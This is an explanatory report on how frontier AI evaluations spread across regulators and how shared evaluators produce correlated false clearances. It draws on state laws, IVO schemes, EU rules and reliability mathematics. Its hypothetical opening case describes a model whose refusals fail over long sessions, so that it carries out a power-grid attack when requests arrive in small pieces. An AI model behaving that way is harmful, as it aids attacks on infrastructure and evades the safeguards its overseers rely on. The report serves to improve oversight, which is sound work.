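# Correlated failure when many regulators rely on one evaluator's judgment of a frontier AI model

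## What it means for regulators to share an evaluator

Correlated failure among regulators happens when several of them make the same mistake because they relied on the same source. It has become a practical concern for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before such a model goes on sale, a body outside the company that built it may test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or evade the people supervising it. Few bodies can do that work, so regulators without the staff or access can use another body's finding instead. This saves time and money when the finding is right, but an error in it affects every country that used it.

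### One report, five clearances

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a new model and plans to sell it in five countries. It gives one evaluator four weeks of access before release. In sessions of an hour or two, the evaluator's staff try to get the model to give dangerous help, and it refuses every time. Their forty-page report concludes that the risk is acceptable.

The model has a serious flaw. After many hours of continuous work, which is how customers will use it, its refusals stop working, and it will carry out an attack on a power company if the request arrives in small pieces. No test session ran long enough to show this, because of the session length the staff had chosen weeks before anyone rated the model "acceptable".

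The report then goes to five regulators. The first reads all forty pages and confirms that the evaluator covered each risk listed in national law. The second has an agreement with the evaluator's home government and accepts the conclusion without opening the annexes. The third sends two questions about method and gets good answers. The fourth and fifth see that three respected regulators have cleared the model, and they clear it too.

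Some of these regulators were diligent but still missed the flaw, because it was in the testing itself. Careful reading of a report can catch only errors such as a miscounted score or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Someone who had run such tests might have asked why the sessions were so short, but a regulator that relies on others for its testing is unlikely to employ someone with that experience. Asking the other four regulators would not have helped either, because all five relied on the same evaluator and their agreement added no independent evidence.

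A second, conflicting result would have exposed the flaw. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes a case from 2024 in which the government AI institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US each ran the same mathematics problems on the same model. Singapore first got a score of 89.9 per cent, while the UK got 94.8 and the US 96.4. The three teams checked one another's code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have kept the 89.9, which did not look odd on its own. An score that is too low would matter more on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because it would falsely reassure regulators.

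### The terms

An *evaluator* is a body outside the developer that tests a model, or audits the developer's safety practices, and reports a finding. In a *test*, the evaluator gives the model tasks and measures what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit may include tests, and according to the paper a good one should draw on deep access to non-public information. Good results from a test do not guarantee good results from an audit, or the reverse, because a model can pass its tests at a company with careless security, and a company can keep immaculate records about a model that nobody outside has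 tested.

A *clearance* is a regulator's decision to let a model go on sale or stay in use. It can be formal or tacit. A regulator tacitly clears a model when it reads a report, has the power to object, and does nothing. A *false clearance* is the clearance of a model with a serious flaw that the evaluation should have found.

A *blind spot* is a kind of flaw that an evaluator is likely to miss every time because of its methods, access or assumptions. In the invented case, the short sessions create a blind spot, because repeating a two-hour test will never reveal what happens on the third day. If the evaluator misses a flaw through bad luck, repeating the same test will often correct the error.

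*Correlated failure* means errors that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Sharing an evaluator makes regulators' errors coincide, without necessarily making any one regulator more likely to err.

### Five forms of sharing

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have shared evaluators for longer than AI regulators have, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, uses the World Health Organization's (WHO) definition of reliance. Under this definition, given in IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a regulator "gives significant weight" to another body's assessment in reaching its own decision and stays responsible for that decision. WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines*, a manual on safety monitoring, describes a range from fully independent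 decisions to mutual recognition. A regulator that relies on another body's assessment must still answer to the public for its decision, but this responsibility does not ensure that anyone examines the product a second time.

Under *mutual recognition*, two jurisdictions accept assessments made under each other's systems. For example, Britain accepts without further review some certificates that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration issues to Australian device makers, and Australia accepts some British certificates in return.

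In *one-way reliance*, one regulator relies on another's judgment, but the other does not rely on its judgment in return. For example, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority offers a shortened review for devices that one of its chosen foreign regulators has already approved. It asks for proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, but it can demand more and makes the final decision itself. How much protection this adds depends on how often the authority asks for more and what it knows to ask about.

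Under *deemed compliance*, the second regulator makes no decision, because a statute treats a developer who has met one law as having met another. Legislators make that judgement once, in advance, for all future models, and no official in the second jurisdiction needs to look at any of them. If compliance with the first law depends on an evaluator's finding, so does compliance with the second, even if the second law doesn't mention evaluators.

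Several regulators can also run a *joint programme*, in which one audit serves them all. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once, and the participating regulators each use the result for their own requirements. These regulators jointly approve the auditors and reassess each one every year. Affiliate members can also use the audit reports, though they take no part in approving or reassessing auditors. The yearly reassessment protects against careless auditors, but much less against flaws in a method that everyone in the programme trusts.

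*Informal reliance* needs no agreement. An evaluator publishes a report, and officials elsewhere use it to decide whether to act. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes one case. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside America with access to judge its safety. Within a week the institute published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. Reassuring findings spread the same way, and governments, companies and researchers now depend on the institute's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. Informal reliance is also the hardest form to undo. An evaluator that changes its mind doesn't know whom to notify, because nobody keeps a list of the officials who were reassured by its report.

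### The case for sharing

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The forum is an association of AI developers, which have reasons to prefer fewer outside tests, but evaluators describe a similar shortage. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), written for a network of ten government evaluators, says that evaluators have limited money, people and time. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body. If every regulator tried to build its own team, they would compete for the same people, and many of the teams would probably be understaffed.

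One strong team can find problems that several thinly staffed ones would miss. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that sees many developers' models can also spot patterns across companies and carry good practice from one to the next. So a regulator that replaces its own mediocre testing with a better evaluator's findings may well lower its own chance of a false clearance. Each regulator can therefore be right to share an evaluator, even though sharing leaves the group more exposed to a single error by that evaluator.

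Access to models is even scarcer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If the best-connected foreign evaluator can lose access this way, twenty national evaluators seem unlikely to each get it. Security is another reason to limit the number of evaluators. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) warn in *Looking Ahead*, a brief on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, that every extra party with sensitive pre-release information is another target for thieves.

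The 17 days also show that sharing an evaluator is risky even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, because every government counting on British findings about new models stood to lose them at the same time.

Repeating the tests takes time and money. If each of the five regulators in the invented case tested the model for four weeks, one after another, the last would finish after twenty weeks, by which time the developer might have a successor ready. Running the tests in parallel would shorten the wait but multiply the number of outsiders with access. Replication also uses a great deal of computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that these models do not give the same output every time, so some disagreements between evaluators will be noise that somebody has to investigate. The *Five-step roadmap* adds that common evaluations would make it cheaper to operate across borders, which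 helps new companies most.

The argument for relying on another evaluator is simpler for small states, because a country with no evaluator, no classified expertise and no leverage over a Californian company must choose between someone else's finding and none. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use each other's work where possible and spend scarce national effort on what only the national authority can do, such as monitoring how products behave once they are on the local market. Demand for findings is also likely to grow, because governments that require tests will have to get the results from somewhere. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

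### Proposals to recognise one another's results

These arguments have led several groups to propose that safety institutes accept each other's evaluations. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) suggested that a model tested by one member of the institutes' network could gain credibility across the whole network, which would spare developers repeated tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, go further and treat recognition as close to unavoidable, because the deepest tests need privileged access and security clearances that an institute may be able to get only for models built in its own country. Under an international agreement, each institute would therefore test its home developers' models, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. They also relay a recommendation for regional institutes to serve states that cannot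 run their own. Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of results as one way the UK institute and the AI Office could work together.

Governments have been more cautious. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices, and to explore coordinated evaluations. It does not commit them to accept each other's verdict on a model.

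The caution is reasonable, and some of the reasons for it come from the advocates themselves. *Safer together* warns that relying too heavily on a partner institute in a critical area could be very damaging if relations sour. Thurnherr and colleagues want both institutions to interpret results separately where the methods are uncertain, as they often are for frontier models. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. If countries agree to recognise each other's results, a hedged finding in one could be treated almost as a safety certificate in another. The parallel with medicine is weaker here than it looks, because IMDRF expects a regulator to have evidence that the other authority's requirements satisfy its own, and frontier AI has few settled requirements to compare. Even in medicine, the *Statement from Global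 Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance*, from ICMRA, a coalition of medicines authorities, insists that reliance should not replace building expertise at home.

Separate evaluations protect less than one might hope, because harm from AI crosses borders. If four of five independent regulators refuse a model and the fifth clears it, an attacker in the fifth country can still use it against the other four. Separate evaluations help largely by exposing disagreement, since four refusals give the fifth regulator a reason to look again. If all five rely on the same report, they have no such reason, however dangerous the model is. Regulators have to decide when the saving from a shared evaluator is worth the risk that everyone who relies on it will be wrong together.

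## How one finding reaches many AI regulators today

As of December 2026, no regulator seems to be legally required to accept another government's finding about a frontier model. Illinois has passed a law that would let a federal audit replace its own, but Congress has not yet required one. For now, findings spread mostly through published reports and auditors whom developers hire.

### The state safe harbours

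California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that follow nearly the same template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers operate in these states and nationwide.

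Each of the three laws has a safe harbour, a clause that lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead. These clauses excuse developers from very different obligations, although they look similar.

California lets developers follow a federal standard in place of its own rules only for incident reporting. Under the statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The document's purpose must also be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then counts as compliant with the state law's section on incident reporting, but it must still publish a framework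 and follow it.

New York copied this arrangement and added a safeguard. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, a developer using the federal route must send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, accurately describes the provision as federal reciprocity for incident reporting. Neither state has offered to accept a federal finding that a model is safe.

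Illinois has come much closer to doing so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538 104th General Assembly*, a developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as compliant with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. But the conditions are stricter than California's. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, whereas California requires only that the standard be intended to address that risk. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules at least as strict as Illinois's own.

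### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Of the three states, only Illinois has an audit duty that a federal audit could replace. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary, though the developer can require it to read documents on the premises and take no notes.

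The signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

An auditor could do all of this well and still miss the flaw in the five-country example, because the auditor's job is to check whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require. If the developer's framework calls for two-hour test sessions, the auditor can find compliance by confirming that the sessions took place. The law does not stop the auditor from asking whether two hours is long enough, but the list of required contents does not require the auditor to test the model.

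Illinois does not license auditors, so each developer picks its own. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may lack safety expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A few firms could therefore end up auditing most of the large developers.

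Officials in California, New York or the European Union will be able to read the redacted Illinois audit reports on developers' websites, and they may rely on them even though no law requires it. California already requires large developers to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, and New York will do so from January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois audit will be an obvious thing for developers to cite, even though it assesses something different from a test of the model.

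### How one federal audit could serve three states

Suppose Congress required annual audits as strict as Illinois's, along with incident reporting, and left the state laws in place. Illinois would designate the federal law, and the developer would declare that it intended to follow that law. One auditor would examine the developer under the federal rules, and the developer would no longer need a separate audit for Illinois. In California and New York, compliance with the federal law would cover only incident reports. Those states have no audit of their own, so any official there who wanted an outside opinion would probably turn to the federal audit.

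Only Illinois would have given up a check, and its officials might not receive the federal audit that replaced it, because the Illinois safe harbour does not expressly require anyone to send the state a copy. A legislature could easily add that requirement, as New York's rule on copies shows.

A mistaken audit would not formally prevent the Illinois attorney general from enforcing the state act. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, points out that the developer complies only to the extent that it actually meets the federal standard, and that falling short violates the state act. But an attorney general needs some reason to suspect that the audit was wrong, and the state would have no second audit to provide one.

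Current federal policy probably does not meet the Illinois conditions. They require a federal standard that mandates audits, whereas a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins thinks a later federal framework with audits, incident reporting and risk assessments could qualify.

### Licensed verification organisations

Legislators have also begun to approve the evaluators themselves. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an evaluator that a government has licensed or designated to check AI systems or their developers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the American laws and bills on the subject as of October 2026. Four of them set up or propose IVO schemes that bear on frontier models:

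| Scheme | Status | Who approves IVOs | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; the state has until January 2028 to set criteria | Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, as a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, large frontier developers |
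| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

California's law regulates evaluators, not developers. The enacted text, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces as *SB 813* (2026), explicitly allows developers to operate in the state without hiring an IVO. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to report what it found about any model. California could therefore approve an evaluator, and thereby raise its standing in other states, without ever seeing one of its findings. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, and according to CIO Dive the governor signed the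 two together.

SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable by allowing the use of audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements". An audit written for Illinois might therefore be of some use in California. How much is unclear, because the clause is in the section on how evaluators qualify as IVOs, and California has no audit requirement for such an audit to satisfy.

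Courts may rely on these findings before regulators do. In California, a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit done under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe Connecticut's pilot as giving verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If an IVO misses a flaw, its finding could help the developer defend itself against people harmed by that flaw. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has required an evaluation of the pilot, with recommendations.

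The federal proposals would create a much more direct channel. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, section 112 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license the IVOs. Each large developer would retain an IVO to check that the developer followed its framework and to judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In making that second judgment, which the Illinois audit does not clearly cover, the IVO could object to two-hour test sessions.

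The IVO would report to CAISI, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive every audit and assessment. If all fifty did, fifty-one authorities would read the work of a single evaluator chosen by the developer. For three years after enactment, section 121 would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, so the authorities could not easily compare that work with anything else. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), says this could include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit might then disappear in the year it was due to begin. Most states have no audit now, though, so their attorneys general would gain a report without losing anything.

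The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill, as the *Washington Examiner* reported. It would apply IVO assessments to "very large" developers. The official summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), says state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could then help enforce the act. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

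### Auditors hired by promise

Voluntary commitments are moving faster than legislation. In September 2026 the largest American developers signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. This may not matter if the auditors adapt their work once the standards appear. Because the agreement to hire auditors is voluntary, it seems unlikely to satisfy Illinois, which wants a federal document that requires audits.

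Two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already gone further. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September both companies committed to hosting independent evaluators internally, with access to models before release and privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Evaluators inside a company can see things that a four-week visitor cannot, such as a test that the staff abandoned. But the company still controls the terms, and Kalkar and colleagues say that disputes over the right to publish have already begun. If evaluators can't publish freely, regulators elsewhere may hear only the reassuring findings.

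### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act for all 27 EU member states. If it misses a dangerous model, the error affects every member state at once, even without an agreement between national regulators to rely on each other's findings.

Developers can show that they meet the act's duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, or if the new model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, normally one that has already been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable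 result.

A developer can claim that a new model is similarly safe to a reference model only if it finds no materially different ways the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher on suitable benchmarks of dangerous capability, and the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards likely to raise the risk. This is sensible for minor updates, since a new outside evaluation of each one would waste evaluators' limited time. But it also lets a finding about one model carry over to the next. If the reference model has a weakness that appears only in long sessions, and its evaluators never ran one, its successor can have the same weakness, match it on every benchmark and go on sale without another outside test.

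An agreement under Article 39 of the EU AI Act would not allow an American evaluator to clear a frontier model for Europe. Article 39 lets assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain products for the European market. Under the Act, notified bodies certify high-risk AI systems, such as some systems for biometric identification. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter with no certification step, so no European notified body clears them either.

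### Mutual recognition and the International Network

There appears to be no binding agreement on mutual recognition of frontier evaluations. The partnership between Britain and Canada aims for compatible standards but does not bind either country to recognise the other's evaluations, and the American safe harbours only provide for states to defer to the federal government.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 as a technical forum. Its tasks were to coordinate research, develop common testing practices, help members interpret results and include countries at different stages of development. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network does not license evaluators or clear models, and membership does not oblige a government to accept another member's results. It influences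 members through the testing methods they develop together. If ten institutes adopt the same method, they may all reach the same wrong answer without relying on one another's findings.

### Whether findings should transfer

Some developers want regulators to go further. In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American developers down. The argument has some merit, because if three states ask for the same document in three formats, the developer's safety staff spend time on paperwork that doesn't make anyone safer.

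The request is flawed because signing a code or an agreement shows only what a developer has promised. The developer signs before any evaluation, and California would have accepted the signature in place of duties that the state could check for itself. The law that Newsom signed the following month did not adopt the idea. Its safe harbour covers only incident reporting and excludes foreign codes. The proposal later reappeared in Illinois, in a bill separate from SB 315. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have treated a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

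Kalkar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They say a finding holds only within the boundary of the evaluation that produced it. The evaluator should record the version tested, its permitted uses, its users, the tools connected to it, its safeguards and anything the evaluation left out. A finding should not transfer automatically to another setting, group of users or jurisdiction, because a system's risks change with its configuration and use. A new version needs a new review. By this standard, an annual audit of a company provides rather little evidence about a model that the company releases four months later.

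The authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from a rule that calls for more evaluation. Their argument is still persuasive for AI in use, such as a system that screens job applicants, where a different labour law or language can change the result. It is weaker for the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address. A model that can help design a pathogen in Chicago can also do so in Lyon, and repeating the whole evaluation in each country would take up the time of scarce experts. The word "automatically" allows a compromise in which the second regulator checks whether the model version, safeguards and users in its jurisdiction match those in the report, and asks for new tests only where they differ.

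Such a check would catch a finding that someone had overstated, but not one that was wrong from the start, like the report in the five-country case.

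## How to calculate the risk of a shared miss

How well separate evaluators guard against a wrong finding depends on how often they all make the same mistake. The calculation starts from the miss probability, which is the chance that an evaluator fails to find a serious flaw when one exists. The figures below therefore apply only to models with such a flaw, and the risk for an average new model is lower because some models have none.

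### One evaluator or five

Suppose five regulators are deciding whether to clear a flawed model, and every available evaluator has a 0.1 chance of missing the flaw. Each regulator clears the model if its evaluator misses it. If all five share an evaluator, there is a 0.1 chance of five false clearances and a 0.9 chance of none. If each has its own evaluator and the misses are independent, each regulator has a separate 0.1 chance of a false clearance. The expected number of false clearances is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared evaluator they happen all together or not at all.

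| | One shared evaluator | Five independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false clearances | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one regulator errs | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Chance that all five err | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

If five independent evaluators each miss 10% of flawed models, the chance that at least one misses a given flawed model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Out of 100 flawed models, a single shared evaluator with the same miss rate would let about 10 into all five countries. Separate evaluators would let about 41 into at least one country, but about 33 of those would get into only one.

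If each country bears only the harm from its own clearances, only the expected number of false clearances matters, and sharing an evaluator doesn't change it. A regulator that cares only about its own citizens faces a 0.1 risk either way, so it has no reason to pay for a separate evaluator. The five countries together might still prefer separate evaluators, because simultaneous disasters can be worse than the same number spread out. If attackers black out one country, its neighbours can send engineers and spare parts, but not if they have blackouts too.

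When harm crosses borders, whether a shared evaluator is safer than separate ones depends on how the other regulators respond when one refuses the model. If they ignore the refusal, a single false clearance exposes everyone. The chance of at least one false clearance is 0.1 with a shared evaluator and 0.41 with separate ones, so sharing is safer. If they withdraw their clearances, the model stays on sale only when all five regulators err, which is 10,000 times less likely with separate evaluators.

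Real regulators would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a refusal in one country takes the model off the market everywhere with probability *w*. With separate evaluators, the model stays on sale somewhere with probability 0.00001 + 0.4095 × (1 − *w*), which is below the shared evaluator's 0.1 only if *w* exceeds about 0.76. So for harms that cross borders, five separate evaluators are safer only if one refusal stops the model everywhere more than about three times in four. A regulator that has already told its public that the model is acceptable would find it hard to follow another country's refusal, and a rule forcing it to follow any refusal would also spread false alarms.

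### Common causes

The figure of 0.00001 is correct only if the evaluators' misses are independent. They are not independent if all five evaluators share a weakness, such as test sessions that are too short. Backup equipment has the same problem, because two pumps with the same badly designed seal can fail together.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which divides failures into those that affect one component and those that affect the whole group. When a common cause occurs, every component in the group fails at once, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software company PTC's manual. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, covers this method and two more detailed ones.

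Let *q* be the probability that an evaluator misses a flaw, and β the share of its misses that come from the common cause. The probability that all the evaluators miss the flaw is then at least βq, however many there are. The basic version of the method leaves out the small additional chance that they all miss it independently.

Suppose five evaluators each miss 30 per cent of flaws, and a fifth of those misses come from a cause common to all five. That cause alone makes them all miss the same 6 per cent of flaws (0.2 × 0.3). Separate misses that happen to coincide add only about 0.1 of a percentage point. If all the misses were independent, 0.24 per cent of flaws would get past all five evaluators.

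One better evaluator that misses 5 per cent of flaws would therefore do better than all five combined. Adding more weak evaluators wouldn't change this, because their combined miss rate falls from about 12 per cent with two to about 7.5 per cent with three, but never below 6 per cent. In general, one strong evaluator does better than any number of weak ones if its miss probability is lower than βq, which in this example means whenever β is above a sixth. If the weak evaluators were fully independent, three of them would do better than the strong one, because together they would miss only 2.7 per cent.

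This comparison favours the weak evaluators because it assumes that if any one of them finds the flaw, the model is kept off every market. If regulators ignore one another's refusals, a country with its own weak evaluator clears 30 per cent of flawed models, compared with 5 per cent if it shares the strong one.

There seems to be no published estimate of β for evaluators of frontier models. The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause makes every evaluator miss a flaw, whereas many flaws are hard but not impossible to find. An evaluator with patient staff might run one long session and find a flaw that the other four missed.

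### Why separate evaluators still miss the same flaws

Some flaws are harder to find than others, which is enough to make evaluators' misses coincide. The mathematics comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the independent failures its advocates hoped for are very unlikely, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle correctly. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to what AI evaluators do.

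Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator misses a particular flaw. It is low for an obvious flaw and high for an obscure one. The derivation takes three steps:

1. For any one flaw, two evaluators who work separately both miss it with probability θ × θ = θ².
2. Nobody knows in advance which flaw a model has, so the chance that both miss it is the average of θ² over all flaws, written E[θ²].
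3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between flaws, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives **E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)**.

If misses were independent, the risk of a shared miss would be E[θ]², the average miss probability squared. The actual risk exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk whenever some flaws are harder to find than others.

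Suppose θ is 0.1 for 90 per cent of flaws and 0.9 for the other 10 per cent, the hard ones. An evaluator misses 18 per cent of flaws on average. Two evaluators both miss (0.9 × 0.1²) + (0.1 × 0.9²) = 9 per cent, compared with 0.18², or about 3.2 per cent, if their misses were independent. When the first evaluator misses a flaw, the flaw has an even chance of being a hard one, so the second evaluator's chance of missing it rises from 18 to 50 per cent.

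The gap widens as evaluators are added. Five evaluators would together miss about 5.9 per cent of flaws, roughly 300 times the 0.02 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Almost all of these are hard flaws, which each new evaluator has a one in ten chance of catching. A single evaluator that missed 5 per cent would again miss fewer flaws than the five combined. The beta-factor example is a special case of this formula, in which 6 per cent of flaws are impossible to find (θ = 1) and the rest are equally difficult.

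Misses coincide because some flaws are harder to catch than others, not because the average miss probability is high. If two evaluators each have a 50% chance of missing any given flaw, adding the second still halves the number of misses. If both are excellent except on the same kind of flaw, the second adds very little, even though each has a much better record than the evaluators in the first case.

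The same variation means that voting can make some misses more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if most programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. In the example above, one evaluator misses a hard flaw 90 per cent of the time, but a majority of five misses it 99 per cent of the time. Voting still lowers the overall miss rate, from 18 to about 11 per cent, because it nearly always catches the easy flaws. But if regulators let a majority overrule the one evaluator that found something, they would do worst on the flaws that most evaluators miss.

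### Evaluators with different weaknesses

So far, every evaluator has found the same flaws hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let two methods have different patterns of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that methods A and B miss a given flaw, the chance that both miss is:

**E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

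The covariance is positive if the methods tend to miss the same flaws and negative if each tends to catch the flaws the other misses. When it is negative, the two evaluators are less likely to both miss a flaw than independent ones would be.

Suppose method A misses 10 per cent of the flaws that appear in short conversations and 50 per cent of those that appear only in long ones. Method B has the opposite pattern, and the two kinds of flaw are equally common, so each method misses 30 per cent overall. Two evaluators whose misses were independent would both miss 9 per cent of flaws. Two evaluators using method A would both miss 13 per cent, but one using A and one using B would both miss only 5 per cent. A second evaluator therefore reduces the risk of a shared miss more if it works differently from the first.

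Littlewood and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others by running the programs. In one program, the two groups struggled with different faults. One fault was missed by 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the readers, while another was missed by 81 per cent of the readers but only 28 per cent of the testers. A reader and a tester working separately would both miss 17.9 per cent of this program's faults. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 21.7 per cent. Two readers would both miss 25.3 per cent.

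In the other program, the mixed pair's miss rate was 19.9 per cent, slightly above the 19.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. This was still lower than for two readers, who would miss 23.5 per cent, or two testers, who would miss 28.2 per cent. Different methods can therefore be worth combining even if their misses are positively correlated.

Eight faults per program is a small sample, so chance could explain why the two methods missed fewer faults together than independence would predict. The researchers also planted only faults that either method could find. That excluded the flaws that should worry regulators most, which no current method can find and every pair of methods would therefore miss together.

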